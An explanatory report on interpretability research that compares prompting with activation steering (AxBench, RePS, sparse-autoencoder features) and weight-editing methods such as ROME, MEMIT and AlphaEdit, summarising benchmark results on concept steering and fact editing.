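# Why prompting a language model often works better than steering or editing its internals

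## What prompts, steering vectors and weight edits change inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train such a model once, at great expense. Afterwards, they or their users often want it to behave differently, for example to keep to a subject or use a fact that has changed since training. The simplest way is prompting, which means adding text to the input and leaving the model unchanged. Activation steering instead alters the numbers that pass through the network while it runs, and knowledge editing alters the weights, the stored numbers that training produced.

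Steering vectors and weight edits are closely tied to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that prompting outperforms more invasive methods in many settings. This is surprising because steering and editing act directly on the model's internals, while a prompt may be only a few sentences of instruction. The possible explanations depend on what each method changes.

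### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers). GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model used in many of the experiments, uses 1,600 numbers per token. Large models can use tens of thousands.

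From there each token has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and no layer overwrites it. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

h_new = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

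Here h is the activation, the vector for one token at one layer. Attn is the output of the layer's attention part, which also draws on other tokens' activations, and MLP is the output of its feed-forward part. So at any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

Attention moves information from one token to another. An attention layer contains several "heads" that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the activation by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. These proportions determine how much information the head takes from each token, and the values contain that information. The head mixes the values in these proportions and uses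 another matrix to add the mixture to the current token's stream.

Inside the model, information flows only from earlier words to later ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The vector at "bar" is the same in both sentences because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later.

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's activation by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's weights, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and many facts seem to come from them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the embeddings of the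 subject ("The Space Needle", for instance) lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored internal states to their noise-free values and measured how much of that probability returned. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

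In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the middle layers add several facts about the tower to the stream at "Tower", because the text up to that point doesn't determine which one the sentence will need. Attention in later layers then copies the location to the stream at "in". The last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final activation at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities. "Paris" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

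### Where each method enters

In-context editing, the prompting version of changing a fact, puts a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" in front of the text. The new tokens get embeddings, streams, and keys and values at every layer, and later tokens attend to them as they would to any other text. The weights stay the same, and the activations at later tokens change only because the model computes them from a different input. Prompting a model to write about a subject works the same way. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, tell a model that it "must always incorporate the concept of baseball" into its responses, then give the actual request.

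Steering leaves the text as it is and replaces an activation partway through the run:

h → h + αz

The vector z is the steering vector and the number α is the steering strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described an early steering method in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a strength, and added the result to the model's activations while it processed another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A wedding vector added to GPT-2 XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 percent to over 90 percent.

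Other methods average the difference over many pairs of examples and add the vector at every step of the answer. Either way, z is usually fixed in advance, so it doesn't change with the user's question.

An edit changes the weights:

W → W + ΔW

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from Meng and colleagues, changes the second feed-forward matrix of a single middle layer so that the activation typical of the subject's last token produces an output that leads to the new answer. The change stays in the model for every user and prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, also changes weights, but usually many more of them and with less control over which ones.

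*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares a run of the model to a path across a landscape that the weights define. A prompt moves the starting point, steering deflects the path partway, and fine-tuning reshapes the landscape. In this picture, a knowledge edit reshapes the landscape in one spot.

### The Golden Gate Bridge: features and sparse autoencoders

Steering a model towards a subject first requires finding a vector for that subject. Most methods assume that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, called features. The further an activation extends in a feature's direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and pushing activations in that direction should bring the concept into the output. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation, since some concepts appear to have curved or otherwise more complicated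 shapes.

A model probably needs far more concepts than it has dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that it stores them along directions that overlap slightly. On a sheet of paper, only two lines can cross at right angles. Any third line leans towards at least one of them, so moving along the third also means moving partly along that line. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that overlap only slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

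If it holds, no single number in an activation needs to stand for anything in particular, and researchers need a tool to pull the features apart. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature direction, each f measures how active that feature is (never below zero), and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most of the f's at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in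 the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping is a form of steering. Jørgensen and Hansen write out the procedure: split the activation x into features, replace one feature's value f with a chosen constant c, rebuild the activation, and add back whatever the SAE failed to capture. The other terms cancel, leaving x + (c − f)d, where d is the feature's direction. This is the steering formula with a strength that varies from token to token so that the feature always ends up at c.

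Anthropic put the altered model online for a day. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and distinguishes it from fine-tuning and from a system prompt (standing instructions attached to every input) that tells the model to play a bridge. A user who wanted bridges in the answers could also have typed a request for them, and one can test which method gives better answers.

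### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Knowledge editing can change a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* examines such edits, made with the ROME method, mostly in GPT-2. The edit looks impressive when the prompt names the tower, because the model can do more than repeat the word "Rome". For example, it can place the tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy".

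The edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome doesn't show up when the prompt leaves out the tower's name. Prompted about Rome, the model still produces the Colosseum, and prompted about Paris, it still places the tower there. Similarly, after an edit that made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, prompts containing his name gave French, but prompts that used "founder of Amazon" instead did not reliably do so. ROME ties the new answer to the activation at the subject's last token, so a prompt without the subject's tokens may never produce an activation close enough to trigger that answer.

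A person told that the tower had moved to Rome would revise all of this at once, or at least notice that something needed revising. Someone who puts that statement in a prompt hopes the model will do the same.

### What counts as better

Comparisons of steering and prompting have to measure fluency and relevance as well as strength of effect. Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge in most of its answers, which is a very strong effect, but the bridge toll was not a very useful answer to a question about ten dollars. AxBench, a steering benchmark that Jørgensen and Hansen use, has another language model rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether the concept appears naturally, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether the English is fluent. It combines the ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest rating the most weight. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of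 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

Stronger steering often improves one quality of a model's text while worsening another, so whether it helps overall depends on what the text is for. In one model, a steering vector that Turner and colleagues used against toxic text lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised their measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

For facts, two other measures matter more. Portability is how well a changed fact carries over to questions that depend on it, such as questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or need several steps. The tower edit has poor portability. Locality is how well the change leaves unrelated answers as they were. The LessWrong post reports a locality failure from another project, in which a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".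 Tests can easily miss such failures. One standard benchmark that Meng and colleagues ran checks each edit with one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. They found its measure of damage too insensitive, which is partly why they built a harder benchmark.

A prompt may lose its effect when a user insists that the tower is in Paris, or when a long conversation buries the instruction. Barez and colleagues point out that models can follow instructions less well as a conversation grows, and that an attack which bypasses the prompt reaches an unmodified model. Weight edits remain in place however long the conversation gets, but this does not guarantee that the model will keep stating the edited fact when a user disputes it.

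The methods also differ in the computation and effort they require. A prompt takes up room in the input and needs processing, but anyone can write one in a minute and delete it again. A steering vector requires one addition per token once somebody has found it, but finding it through an SAE requires training the SAE first. An edit takes some computation to make, then adds none when the model runs. A method can easily do better on one measure and worse on another, so saying that prompting "works better" means little without specifying the measure.

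### The puzzle

Turner and colleagues give a reason to expect internal methods to outperform prompting. Suppose a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may well contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. But its training text contained no eloquent mathematics, so an accurate imitator gives such text a low probability, and no prompt may be able to elicit it. Adding vectors to the activations might switch on both kinds of machinery together.

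A prompt affects a model's answer by changing its activations. Someone who could set the activations freely could in principle reproduce the effect of any prompt, and produce other effects too. So when steering works less well than a prompt, the particular change someone made must have been worse than the one the model computed from the text, since steering is not less powerful in principle. Much the same is true of weight edits, except that an edit has to work for every later input, not just the current one.

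Researchers have three main explanations for this. The first is superposition. If features overlap, then a push along one direction, or a change to one matrix, also disturbs features unrelated to the goal. The second is the model's learned skill at using context. The model was trained to use text, often including many instructions, and a prompt draws on all of that training, while an added vector may bypass much of it. For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline. The third is distribution shift, which here means unfamiliar internal states rather than unfamiliar tasks or inputs. An intervention can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the later layers may handle it badly because they learned to work with ordinary states.

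## How steering compares with prompting

Until 2025, benchmarks for steering covered only a few methods, mostly at small scale. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with eleven other methods on the same concepts and kinds of request. Prompting had the highest average score, and most steering methods scored far lower. Later methods have narrowed the gap and in a few tests closed it, so the size of prompting's lead varies considerably with the method, the concept and the model.

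### The AxBench test

AxBench uses two open models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Both are instruction-tuned, meaning Google trained them further to carry out requests. A test concept is a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and the task is to answer an ordinary request while bringing the concept in. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model. They took the concepts from lists of labels that language models had written for SAE features.

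For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers that included the concept. The Gemma model itself wrote 72 ordinary answers to other requests. Most of the steering methods learn from these examples. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction based on the concept's description, and the instruction goes before the request.

The test requests come from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of typical requests to an assistant, with ten for each concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept. They used five of the requests to pick the best value and the other five to score it. Another language model then judged the answers. With c, r and f for its ratings of the concept, relevance and fluency, the harmonic mean is:

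score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1, for example, give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. As any rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit, so a single rating of zero makes the whole score zero. An answer can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If a method averages 0.2, at least 80 percent of its answers scored zero, since every other answer scored at least 1.

### How each method finds its vector

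Difference in means is the simplest method. It averages the activations over the examples with the concept, does the same for the examples without it, and subtracts:

z = mean(h with concept) − mean(h without concept)

This takes no training, but z contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of text. In AxBench, different models wrote the two sets in response to different requests, so part of z may reflect GPT-4o-mini's style or the choice of subject.

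An SAE already has a direction d for each of its features, so the SAE method needs no examples. It sets z = d for the feature whose label gave the concept. Wu and colleagues also tried using the examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, but this version steered slightly worse.

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns its vector w by training. For each token it first takes a reading of how far the activation extends along w, counting negative values as zero:

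reading = max(0, h · w)

It then averages the k largest readings in the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every activation. Training adjusts w so that this addition raises the probability the model gives to the answers that contain the concept. A penalty pushes the remaining readings towards zero. The same direction therefore has to both detect and produce the concept. After training, researchers can use w like any other steering vector and choose its strength.

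AxBench also includes fine-tuning methods. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) learns a small change to the weights. LoReFT (low-rank representation finetuning) leaves the weights unchanged and learns a change to the activations. This change depends on the activation it acts on, so it differs from token to token. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but by this report's definition it is a form of steering.

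### The scores

| Model and layer | Prompt | LoReFT | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference in means | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

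The SAE average of 0.165 means that at least 83 percent of the answers scored zero. For difference in means, at least 76 percent did. Detecting a concept well did not help much with steering. A linear probe, a classifier that recognised the concepts about as well as any method in the benchmark, scored only 0.098 when Wu and colleagues steered with its direction.

Prompting is also far from perfect. Its average score is less than half of the maximum, and on the smaller model more than a quarter of the prompted answers scored zero. Some of the concepts, such as code with syntax errors, are awkward to work into an answer.

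On the smaller model, LoReFT and prompting score almost the same, and ReFT-r1 is not far behind at the earlier layer. On the larger model, prompting scores much higher, but ReFT-r1 does not improve. Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1, averaged over the two layers, grows from 0.14 on the smaller model to 0.56 on the larger one.

One problem with steering is that answers become less relevant as its strength increases. Wu and colleagues found a steady decline for every method. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell as they raised the strength. The best strength is therefore a compromise between expressing the concept and staying relevant, and on many requests no strength works well.

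Jørgensen and Hansen print two answers that show how this happens. They steered the 9B model with a feature for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing, which scored 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, making the overall score 0. When they steered with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. Few people would want that reminder, but the answer scored 1.5.

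### Attempts to close the gap

Training a steering vector on pairs of contrasting answers can improve it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), which uses two answers to each request, one with the target concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely relative to the other when the vector is added, and less likely when the activation's component along the vector is removed. An earlier method of this kind also tried to keep the steered model close to the original, which makes it harder to produce text the original would hardly ever write, such as a programming answer about the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS drops that restriction and varies the steering strength at random during training.

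On the 2B model, RePS vectors scored 0.756 at layer 10, above the prompt, and 0.606 at layer 20, below it. On the 9B model they scored 0.892 and 0.624, compared with about 1.07 for the prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested two larger models from the Gemma 3 family. The vectors scored 1.230 on the 12B model and 1.269 on the 27B model, while prompts scored 1.486 and 1.547. These tests used only 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so the scores can be compared within each model but not with those from the smaller models. The RePS vector reached 83 percent of the prompt's score on the 9B model (at its better layer), 83 percent on the 12B and 82 percent on the 27B, so unlike ReFT-r1, it did not fall further behind as the models grew.

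*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer to compute a new steering vector for each request. This transformer takes a written instruction, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the main model's activations for the request. HyperSteer then adds the resulting vector at layer 20. After training on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench, it scored higher than prompting on the 9B model for concepts in its training set (1.091 compared with 1.075), but lower for new concepts (0.934 compared with 1.091).

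HyperSteer has therefore caught up with prompting only on familiar concepts, while a prompt can name any concept at once. It also has much in common with prompting. The second network starts as a partial copy of Gemma, so it can already interpret instructions, and in a small test it did worse when it started from random weights. A version that read only the instruction, and so gave every request the same vector, also did worse, scoring 0.751 on the familiar concepts. Other methods borrow from prompting more directly. Prompt Steering Replacement, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), imitates a prompt's effect on activations and compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proposes Prefix Steering, which also combines prompting and steering.

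Jørgensen and Hansen replied in defense of SAEs in May 2026. They suspected that the features steered badly in AxBench because the labels were wrong. They labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts, instead of asking a language model what each feature means. If a feature of the 9B model was active in posts tagged "baseball" and mostly inactive elsewhere, it got the label "baseball". They kept only the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each one.

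On several forums, the features Jørgensen and Hansen selected scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. When they instead picked features at random and used the old labels, they got roughly the old AxBench scores, so the improvement came from the choice of features and labels. Prompts still scored higher overall, and the simpler labels raised the prompts' scores too. The gap between features and prompts mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the main remaining problem for feature steering is relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" to the model.

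Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but because the selection excluded poor matches, it doesn't show that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a user might want. The method also failed to steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs.

### Why the same method works on one input and fails on another

Steering can backfire on some inputs even when it helps on average. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat. Each test question had two possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", only one of which showed the behaviour. Braun compared the scores that the model gave to the two answer tokens with and without the vector. The vectors helped on average, but for about a third of the questions they moved the model towards the answer that didn't show the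 behaviour. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours.

Better training examples didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, some including explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly better than the rest. A related paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports that 29 to 43 percent of shifts went the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

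Braun traced the failures to the geometry of the activations. Each pair of training examples gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. The average represents the differences well when they point in similar directions, but when they point in many directions, they partly cancel, and the average is short and resembles none of them. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the hardest, it was more than four times as long. Because the differences within a behaviour have similar lengths, the typical angle between a single difference and the steering vector was roughly 60 degrees for the easiest behaviours and more than 75 degrees for the hardest (90 degrees would mean no alignment).

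Vectors were also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour formed two separate clusters along the steering direction. Both findings suggest that some behaviours have no single direction that works for every input. If so, computing a fixed vector more carefully would not solve the problem. The experiment shows that steering is erratic, but Braun did not test how often a prompt fails on the same questions, so we can't conclude that prompting is more reliable.

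Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. They steered with difference-in-means vectors at layer 15, and their prompts began "You are", followed by a description of the persona. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100. On personality traits such as extraversion, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. On undesirable behaviours such as manipulation, the scores were 71.3 and 69.4. But when the model had to impersonate public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1.

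Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can strengthen a general tendency but cannot easily supply knowledge. To answer as Marie Curie, a model needs different facts about her life and work for different questions, but a single vector has to work for all of them. When a prompt names her, the model can retrieve the relevant facts as it processes each question.

These scores measure only how strongly the behaviour appears, so even the near-ties don't reflect the loss of relevance and coherence under steering. Averaged over all trials, steering scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while the same model with a prompt scored around 80 and 88, respectively. Many of the steered answers would have scored much lower under AxBench's harmonic mean.

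Results also vary between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Two of the methods are meant to compress a set of worked examples into a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of certain attention heads while the model reads prompts with examples, such as pairs of words and their antonyms. A task vector is the activation at one layer after the model has read such a prompt. The researchers then insert the vector while the model processes a new word without any examples, and check whether it still does the task.

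Da Silva and colleagues compared function vectors and task vectors with a prompt containing five examples, using 11 simple tasks such as antonyms, capital cities and translation. With the original settings, function vectors recovered at least 90 percent of the prompt's accuracy in only 20 percent of the combinations of model and task. A long search for better settings raised this to 52 percent. Task vectors reached the same level of accuracy in 35 percent. The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier one. It helped the first Llama models, on which its inventors had tested it, but did little for most of the others and made some worse.

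### Whether the comparison is fair

Jørgensen and Hansen question prompting as a baseline because developers trained these models to follow instructions, but not to respond sensibly to an added vector. This matters little to someone who just wants the best answer, since most people use instruction-tuned models anyway. It matters more when testing whether researchers have found the right directions inside a network, because a good direction could still lose to a prompt that benefits from a large amount of extra training.

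Steering has advantages of its own in AxBench. The benchmark provides most of the methods with 144 examples for each concept. It also tests every steering vector at 14 strengths and uses the judge's own ratings to choose one, whereas it tries the prompt only once.

A fairer test might use base models, which have had no instruction training. AxBench, RePS and HyperSteer all used instruction-tuned models. Da Silva and colleagues included base models and compared the vectors with a prompt that relied on examples, which base models can also follow. The vectors still fell short in many cases. If instruction training were the reason, they should have done consistently better on base models. Task vectors did, but function vectors did better on average on models that had been trained further. However, the tasks were very simple, and the vectors were meant to reproduce the effect of a prompt rather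 than beat it.

The choice of concepts may have hurt steering more. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and that this partly explains the poor SAE scores. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval without using SAE labels. Its 72 concepts cover personality, sentiment and features of language, and each belongs to one of three levels of detail. In personality, for example, the broad goal might be to express autonomy. The next level asks the model to do so by describing choices as its own, and the last requires the word "self-authored". GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers from 0 to 4 on the same three points as in AxBench. These are the overall scores for personality on Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the AxBench models:

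| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference in means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

For broad traits, the simple difference in means did as well as the prompt, although in AxBench it had scored less than a third as much as the prompt on the same model. The choice of concepts may not be the only reason the results differ. Xu and colleagues built their vectors from pairs of answers to the same question, edited as little as possible, so the differences between the answers should contain less that is unrelated to the concept. But when the task required a particular word, difference in means had no effect in any of the three domains, on this model or on two others, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

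Prompting still led overall on SteerEval. On the Llama model, a prompt with three examples beat every steering vector in all nine combinations of domain and level. So AxBench probably understates how well steering works for general traits, but its ranking holds when the concepts come from another source.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another possible source of bias. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that it rated 0 for a concept that was plainly present. When steered with a feature labelled "cavalry", the model changed "The chicken is ready to eat" into a sentence about a horse, and with a feature for Spain, it wrote a comment in Spanish inside some code. Such mistakes may penalise steering more than prompting, because a steered concept often appears indirectly. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than GPT-4o-mini did, but Jørgensen and Hansen saw no clear bias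 towards either method.

Prompting also beats steering in tests that don't need such a judge. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the model's next token was right. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that prompting still works better on IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed instructions, even though the paper's steering method does well on AxBench.

The comparison is less certain for the most capable models. Steering requires access to activations, so outside researchers have to use open models, and the largest one in these comparisons of concept steering has 27 billion weights. The AxBench results suggest that prompts gain more than vectors as models improve. In the RePS results, the vector stayed at a little over 80 percent of the prompt's score in models with 9 to 27 billion weights, which suggests that the gap remains but doesn't have to widen if the vector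 is well trained.

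## How weight edits compare with stating the fact in the prompt

Changing a fact takes more precision than getting a model to mention a subject, because related answers have to change while unrelated ones stay the same. Bas and Novak's results on Marie Curie suggest that a fixed steering vector is poorly suited to this, so researchers who want to change facts usually edit the weights.

The best-known editing methods, called locate-then-edit, look for the layer where the model recalls a fact, then change that layer's weights. For several years, these edits scored almost perfectly on the standard tests. In newer tests, where the model writes its own answers and researchers make many edits in a row, stating the new fact in the prompt works far better.

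### Moving the Eiffel Tower with ROME

ROME builds on the noise experiments described earlier, which pointed to the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues suspect that any of these layers could store any fact, so they use the same layer for every fact.

They treat the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that converts keys into values. The key is the vector that enters W, and the value is the vector that comes out and is added to the residual stream. These are separate from the keys and values in attention. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

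ROME first finds the tower's key, k. The vector at "Tower" depends partly on the words before it, so ROME puts each of 50 short random texts in front of "Eiffel Tower" and averages the 50 resulting keys.

Next, ROME needs a value v that will make the model answer "Rome". It leaves the weights alone for now and replaces the layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector z. It then adjusts z to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over the random texts:

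−log P("Rome" | the prompt, with output z) + change in predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a"

The first term shrinks as "Rome" becomes more probable. The second grows if z changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Eiffel Tower is, which discourages solutions that make the model treat the tower as something else, such as an Italian football club. The best z is used as v.

The last step changes W so that k produces v:

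W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Wk is the layer's current output for the tower, so the edit must add v − Wk to it. The matrix C describes the keys that W normally receives. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text as C = KKᵀ, where each column of K is one key. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ shrinks the parts of k that lie in directions common among those keys and keeps more of what is distinctive about the tower.

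The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ works as a detector. Multiplied by an incoming key, it gives a number that is large when the key resembles the tower's, and the layer adds Λ to its output in proportion to that number. The denominator of Λ is the number that k itself gets, so k receives exactly the full correction:

W_new k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v

Other keys that activate the detector also get part of the same correction. This is one way that editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower can also affect the model's answers about the Louvre.

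### Editing many facts: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME makes one key produce one exact value. MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once. It computes a weight change, spread across several middle layers, that brings the outputs for all the new keys close to their intended values while altering the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible.

AlphaEdit adds a stricter form of protection. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, build on this method and describe it compactly. Let K₀ contain the keys of facts that should stay the same. AlphaEdit uses a matrix P that removes every direction K₀ uses, so that PK₀ = 0. It then restricts the weight change to the form ΔP, which gives:

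(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

The protected keys therefore produce the same outputs as before. This is called null-space projection, after the null space, the set of directions that K₀ doesn't use. AlphaEdit computes a small change within the null space that brings the edited outputs close to the new values and has little effect on the outputs for keys from earlier edits.

If keys had only two dimensions and all the protected keys lay along the horizontal axis, the edit could respond only to a key's vertical part, so a new key with almost no vertical part would be very hard to edit. Real keys leave hardly any direction completely unused, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if the protected keys use it less than a chosen threshold. The protection is therefore only approximate.

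### Does the location of a fact matter?

Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer where a fact appears to be stored does not predict which layer is best to edit. Edits could work well in layers that the noise experiments had not picked out. This called into question whether the success of such edits supports the idea that the model stores its facts in the layers that the experiments did pick out.

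A successful edit at one layer shows that a change there can alter the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there or that editing another layer would have worked less well. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh information from elsewhere.

This weakens the case for weight editing as an application of interpretability, because locating the fact was supposed to show which weights to edit. ROME's formula may still work, but the noise experiments are not a good guide to where to apply it.

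### Early tests on implied facts

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, was built from 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. For the last two groups, the researchers made up false replacements.

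One of the benchmark's examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six tests then check the edited model's other answers. The model should name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. It should include Carminowe's profession when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings, and name Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should also name Carminowe when a question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson". It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister and give the same answer for his mother.

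Cohen and colleagues prompted the models simply by putting a sentence in front of the question that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. On the random facts, with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, ROME averaged 48.7 percent and the prompt 82.5. With GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, ROME averaged 58.3 and the prompt 81.0. Over all three groups of facts, the prompt led by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 points on LLaMA.

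On popular subjects, LLaMA scored 57.2 for logical consequences with the prompt and 22.0 with ROME. For preserving the subject's other facts, it scored 78.0 with the prompt and 20.6 with ROME. But on recent facts with GPT-NeoX, ROME did better on questions about the new answer, such as the sibling's profession, scoring 54.3 compared with 29.0 for the prompt.

The two methods also failed in different ways. Among 200 failures on LLaMA, the prompted model avoided answering in 71 percent of cases, for example by writing that the answer was unknown, while the edited model did so in 45 percent. The edited model gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for the prompted model. Users would probably prefer "unknown" to a confident mistake.

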